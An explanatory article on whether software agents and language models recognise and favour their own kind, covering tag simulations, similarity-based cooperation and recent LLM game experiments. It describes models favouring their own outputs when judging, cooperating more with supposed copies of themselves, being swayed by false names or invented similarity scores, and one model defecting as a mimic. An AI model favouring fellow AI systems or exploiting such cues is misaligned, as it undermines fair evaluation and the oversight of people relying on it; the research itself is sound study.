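Trust can also affect how similar a face seems. Farmer, McKay and Tsakiris (2013) found that participants saw trustworthy partners' faces as more like their own after playing with them. They also felt closer to these partners, rating them 3.34 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrustworthy ones. Some perceived similarity therefore comes from how a partner has behaved, which a mimic cannot reproduce by copying a face.

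## Can software and AI agents recognise their own kind by surface signs?

A program can usually copy another program's tag instantly and exactly, whereas a person may need years to learn an accent. Some designers have therefore combined tags with records of behaviour, and others have replaced tags with a measure of how similarly two programs make decisions. Researchers have also begun to test whether language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, treat a partner differently when it seems to be one of their own kind.

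### Tags in peer-to-peer networks

In a peer-to-peer network, users' computers exchange files or other services without a central server. Two computers may never deal with each other again, so any one partner has little chance to punish a user who downloads without sharing. Griffiths (2008), in *Tags and Image Scoring for Robust Cooperation*, adapted the 2001 tag program to this setting. The main simulations had 100 agents, each with 49 fixed neighbours and three chances per generation to donate to one of them. Agents could refuse to donate even to a neighbour with an identical tag, and their traits mutated a tenth as often as in the original.

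Griffiths then made some agents cheaters, which accepted donations but never gave any. In some simulations, the other agents relied on tags alone. In others, they also remembered how often their neighbours had recently donated, and became more tolerant if donations outnumbered refusals. For example, if all of an agent's neighbours had donated three times out of four, its tolerance rose by half.

| Share of cheaters | Donation rate, tags alone | Donation rate, tags and observation | Highest rate possible |
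|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62% | 95% | 100% |
| 5% | 18% | 69% | 95% |
| 10% | 16% | 61% | 90% |
| 20% | 17% | 41% | 80% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% | 50% |

With tags alone, the donation rate fell from 62% to 18% when cheaters made up 5% of the population. The other agents donated in about a fifth of their meetings whether the share of cheaters was 5% or half.

Observation raised the donation rate at every share of cheaters, but it did not help agents tell cheaters from helpers. An agent judged its neighbourhood as a whole and became more tolerant towards everyone in it, so cheaters with generous neighbours probably received more donations too. Griffiths reports how often agents donated but not who received the donations, so we can't tell whether assortment improved.

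Griffiths also seems to have kept the share of cheaters constant, so the simulations measure the damage that share does but don't test whether observation can keep cheaters rare. If cheaters had been free to spread, they would probably have ended donations, as Shutters and Hales found in *Tag-mediated altruism is contingent on how cheaters are defined* when cheating was irreversible.

More observation led to more donations. With 10% cheaters, the donation rate rose from 60% when agents had three interactions per generation to 82% when they had 20. But when each agent's neighbours made up only 5% of the network, the rate was 38%, compared with about 15% for tags alone. Griffiths considers neighbourhoods of more than 40–50% of the network unrealistic, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

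Agents in these simulations could not change their neighbours. Hales and Edmonds had earlier designed a system in which agents could do so. It treats an agent's set of network links as its tag. An agent that finds a higher-scoring agent copies its links and behaviour, and so joins its group. A free rider can exploit its neighbours for a while, but as their scores fall, they copy more successful agents elsewhere and leave it with nobody to exploit. Arteconi (2008) reports in *Evolutionary methods for self-organizing cooperation in peer-to-peer networks* that SLAC, an algorithm of this kind, produced high cooperation whatever the network's initial state.

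Copying relies on agents reporting their scores, links and behaviour honestly. In *Greedy Cheating Liars and the Fools who Believe Them*, Babaoglu, Arteconi and Hales (2007) simulated agents that lied, some to increase their own payoff and others to destroy cooperation. The network kept a reasonable level of cooperation despite a limited number of destructive agents, and a certain share of selfish liars even improved some measures of performance.

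One possible reason is that a selfish liar benefits from cooperative neighbours. If it reports a high score and claims to have earned it by cooperating, agents that believe it will start to cooperate. Unlike a destructive liar, a selfish one therefore has a reason to keep the network working.

### Matching tags and matching policies

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) explains that tags cannot protect cooperation between two players who meet only once. Two people might each write a program to play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each chooses a tag from 1 to 100 for the program to display and a policy for how it responds to every possible tag.

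Suppose both programs display tag 7 and cooperate with anyone who displays it. Either player can gain by keeping the tag but switching to defection, because the other program reads only the tag. The same is true of any other tag that a program would cooperate with. So in every Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice, both programs always defect. Evolving populations can still sustain some cooperation as new tags appear, but each cooperative group is temporary.

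Oesterheld and colleagues replaced the tag with a number that measures how different the two policies are. A player that switches its policy to defection now changes the number, so the other program can detect the switch.

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn G each and two defectors earn 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator earns G + 1, and the cooperator earns nothing. This is the donation game with b equal to G and c equal to 1, except that both players can give and each starts with one point.

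In a simple example, G is 3 and each player chooses only a threshold. A player's program cooperates if the difference it observes is no larger than that player's threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each program. If both players choose a threshold of 1, the observed difference never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. The table shows what happens if one player chooses a lower threshold and the other stays at 1.

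| Player's threshold | How often the player cooperates | How often the partner cooperates | Player's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 90% | 2.90 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 75% | 2.75 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% | 2.50 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

Lowering the threshold by a small amount d reduces the player's cooperation rate by 2d, which saves 2d points. But it also reduces the partner's cooperation rate by d, which loses the player Gd points. This never raises the player's score if G is at least 2. Raising the threshold above 1 doesn't help either, because the player already cooperates every time and the gap makes the partner cooperate less. A mimic that kept a matching tag and defected would earn 4, but here no threshold earns more than 3.

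Measuring similarity makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it, because full cooperation is not the only equilibrium. If both players choose a threshold of 0.3, each cooperates 30% of the time, and neither can gain by changing its threshold alone. If both choose zero or less, they always defect.

The measurement must also be credible and relevant. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could supply the measurement, or that agents might see that their policies came from the same code. In the example, the number depends directly on the threshold that determines whether a program cooperates. A measure that compared another feature of the programs would be more like a tag, since a player could match its partner on that feature and still defect.

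Cooperation based on similar policies also differs from green-beard cooperation. A green-beard gene would favour helping an organism that cannot return the help, because the recipient carries a copy of the gene. A player who cares only about its own payoff would have no reason to help in that situation, because the recipient makes no decision that could depend on their similarity.

A stricter approach is to let programs read each other's code. Between 1984 and 2004, four separate works described a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. A mimic that copied the code to pass this test would copy the behaviour too, and so would cooperate as well. But the test excludes useful partners, since programs that always act alike may differ by a single character. In 2022, Critch and colleagues proposed a more flexible program that cooperates if its own cooperation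 implies that the other will cooperate.

Oesterheld and colleagues note that agents rarely have full access to each other's code. Reading it is also impractical for neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, because a network would need to take in another network at least as large as itself, which is much harder than using a single number.

### Can neural networks learn this?

Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of neural networks on a more complex prisoner's dilemma. A network cooperated by reproducing one complicated mathematical function and defected by reproducing another, and it could also do something in between. Each network earned −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks observed a noisy measure of how much their policies differed, and took turns adjusting those policies to do better against each other.

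Networks that started from random settings generally ended up defecting. In all 26 runs, at least one of the two networks scored below −5. Cooperating with similar policies benefits a network only if the other network does the same, so neither would gain by starting alone.

The researchers then prepared each network separately by training it to do well against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated networks. Each network learned to cooperate when the difference was small and defect when the difference was large. After the prepared networks trained against each other, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 runs was −2.77, a little more than halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

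The networks had cooperated almost fully before they trained against each other, so they partly unlearned cooperation during that training. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that preparation against random networks may not teach a network to recognise an uncooperative trained opponent. Such an opponent could be similar enough to receive cooperation without returning it, which would make it a mimic. Another training method, which takes into account how the opponent learns, sometimes produced cooperation without preparation, but its success varied between runs with the same settings.

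### Names and writing styles

Language models can receive cues other than a numerical tag. A model might recognise a partner by its writing style, or the person who sets up the interaction might give the model the partner's name.

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) summarises earlier research on writing style. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that language models evaluating summaries favoured those they had written. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that models could distinguish their own text from text by people and other models. After further training, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. But Davidson and colleagues, also in 2024, asked models to pick out their own answers from a set and found no consistent self-recognition. The models seemed to choose the best answer, regardless of its source.

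This research is only indirect evidence about cooperation. An evaluator gives up nothing by preferring its own summary, and it may prefer that summary because it wrote it to the same standards it uses to judge. Another model could also imitate the style, so favouring familiar writing would not by itself keep mimics out.

Long and Teplica tested names in a 20-round game between two models. In each round, each model received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pool. The program multiplied the pool by 1.6 and split it equally, so each contributed point left the contributor 0.2 points worse off and gave its partner 0.8.

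The researchers paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3. They told each model either that it was playing "another AI agent" or, falsely, that it was playing itself. They also told it to prioritise collective welfare or to maximise its own payoff, or gave it only the rules. Each pair played 100 games with every combination of instructions and partner description.

In a second version, they reworded the instructions, stopped reminding models of their partner's name every round, and no longer asked the models to explain their reasoning. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when it was told it was playing itself.

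| Model | Both told to value collective welfare, first version | Same, second version | Both told to maximise own payoff, first version | Same, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | −0.47 | +2.98 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | −0.26 | +3.25 | +0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +0.35 | +1.96 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | −0.08 | +2.64 | −0.63 |

In the first version, models with collective instructions gave less when they were told they were playing themselves, and models with selfish instructions gave more. Long and Teplica suggest that the name may have led models to take their partner's abilities into account, which could make a generous model guard more against exploitation.

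The effect was much smaller in the second version, though they describe it as slightly smaller. Averaged over all combinations of instructions, the size of the change fell from about 1.8 points to 0.4, and in several cases its direction reversed. The repeated reminders may have caused part of the original effect. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on them in its reasoning, and in one game it counted them.

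In a third version, each model actually played with three copies of itself. When told this, Claude Sonnet 4 with collective instructions gave up to 2.5 points more per round, whereas it had given slightly less in the earlier versions. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The name affected behaviour in many of the experiments but did not consistently make models more helpful to their own kind.

A name would also be easy to fake. The models never saw evidence of their partner's identity, and a false name in the instructions was enough to change how they played. An agent that could insert text into another's instructions could change its behaviour in the same way.

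Even an agent's true name may reveal little about its behaviour. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's models all cooperated 69–72% of the time, so a partner could have predicted their play fairly well from the company's name alone. Google's ranged from 8% to 57%, so a partner would have needed to know the exact model. Cooperation also differed between generations of models, so a name without a version number can become misleading.

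### Telling models how similar they are

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score for another agent instead of a name. They told each model that the other agent's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to its own, and that the other agent had the same information. The models then played one round of the prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earned 2 points each and two defectors earned 1 each, while a lone defector earned 3 and its partner nothing. Each model made ten decisions at every similarity score from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten.

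Without any mention of similarity, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. These were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o chose fairly randomly throughout.

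Many of the cooperating models treated the score as the probability that their partner would make the same choice. Suppose both players intend to defect, and one considers cooperating instead. If its partner also switches with probability s, cooperating earns an average of 2s points, compared with 1 for mutual defection, so switching earns more when s is above 50%. When the researchers increased the benefit of cooperation to the partner, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from scores of 10–30% upwards, as this reasoning predicts.

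Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning is sound. Under evidential decision theory it is, because a player's own choice is evidence of what a similar partner will choose. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter. The player's choice doesn't cause its partner's, so the player should defect even at 100% similarity. GPT-5.4 mini often reasoned this way.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' game, a player who changed its policy also changed the number its partner saw. In this experiment, however, the researchers fixed the score before the models chose, so a model could defect without lowering it. To a player who reasons causally, the score is therefore no better than a tag.

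A similarity score is also as easy to fake as a tag. Gemini, Grok and Qwen sometimes cooperated even when the researchers said that a score existed but was unavailable. In another version, the researchers told models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Of the five models in this version, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified such a score as meaningless, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Gemini and Claude still responded to the score. Kundu and colleagues warn that someone could use invented scores to manipulate agents.

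People can make similar mistakes. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday.

### Scores based on real behaviour

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for five of the models (Gemini, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemma) by asking them questions about morality, personality, expert knowledge and decision theory. One kind of score was based mainly on how often two models gave the same answers. For the other, each model read its partner's answers and explanations and judged how similar the partner was to itself, without seeing its own earlier answers.

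The models then played the prisoner's dilemma, given only the score. With these payoffs, the average payoff is 1 plus the share of cooperative choices, so the published payoffs correspond to the following cooperation rates.

| Questions used for the score | Cooperation when the score came from matching answers | Cooperation when models judged similarity themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Moral choices | 73% | 73% |
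| Personality | 71% | 63% |
| Decision theory | 43% | 55% |
| Expert knowledge | 2% | 62% |

On the expert questions, the two methods rated the same models very differently. Matching answers produced low similarity scores and almost no cooperation because the models' answers differed so much. But when the models read each other's work, they judged themselves to be much more alike. Explanations seem to have contributed to this. Later cooperation was 40% when models judged personality from answers alone, compared with 80% when they judged it from explanations alone.

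A model could exploit this by writing explanations in a familiar style. No model in the experiment tried to do so, but GPT-5.4 mini behaved like a mimic. It defected at every score in the earlier tests, yet all pairs of models received scores between 62% and 99%, except on the matched answers to expert questions. The questions evidently did not measure the difference that mattered most in the game.

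If GPT-5.4 mini always defected and the other four models always cooperated, the cooperation rate would be 80%, the highest rate Kundu and colleagues found. If each model played all five equally often, including copies of itself, the four cooperators would average 1.6 points per game and GPT-5.4 mini would average 2.6. The 1-point gap equals what a cooperator gives up by helping, as in the example where everyone was red.

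More relevant cues might narrow this gap. Kundu and colleagues cite research by Za, Panos and Cuheln (2026) in which cooperation depended on whether models expected a partner to reach the same conclusion, not on whether the partner was the same model. They also cite Meulemans and colleagues (2026), whose agents inferred similarity from records of earlier interactions. A mimic could fake such a record only by cooperating for some time.

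Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding, in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that greater capability was associated with attitudes more favourable to evidential decision theory. Such attitudes could make more capable models more willing to cooperate with similar partners, and so easier for a mimic with a false score to exploit. Future models might, however, examine more critically where a score came from.

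None of these experiments on language models tested whether mimics would spread. The researchers chose which models would play, and agents could not copy more successful ones or be replaced by them. In real use, people might switch to whichever agent earned them the most. A defector that kept receiving high similarity scores would then spread, and how far would depend on how willing its partners were to trust those scores.
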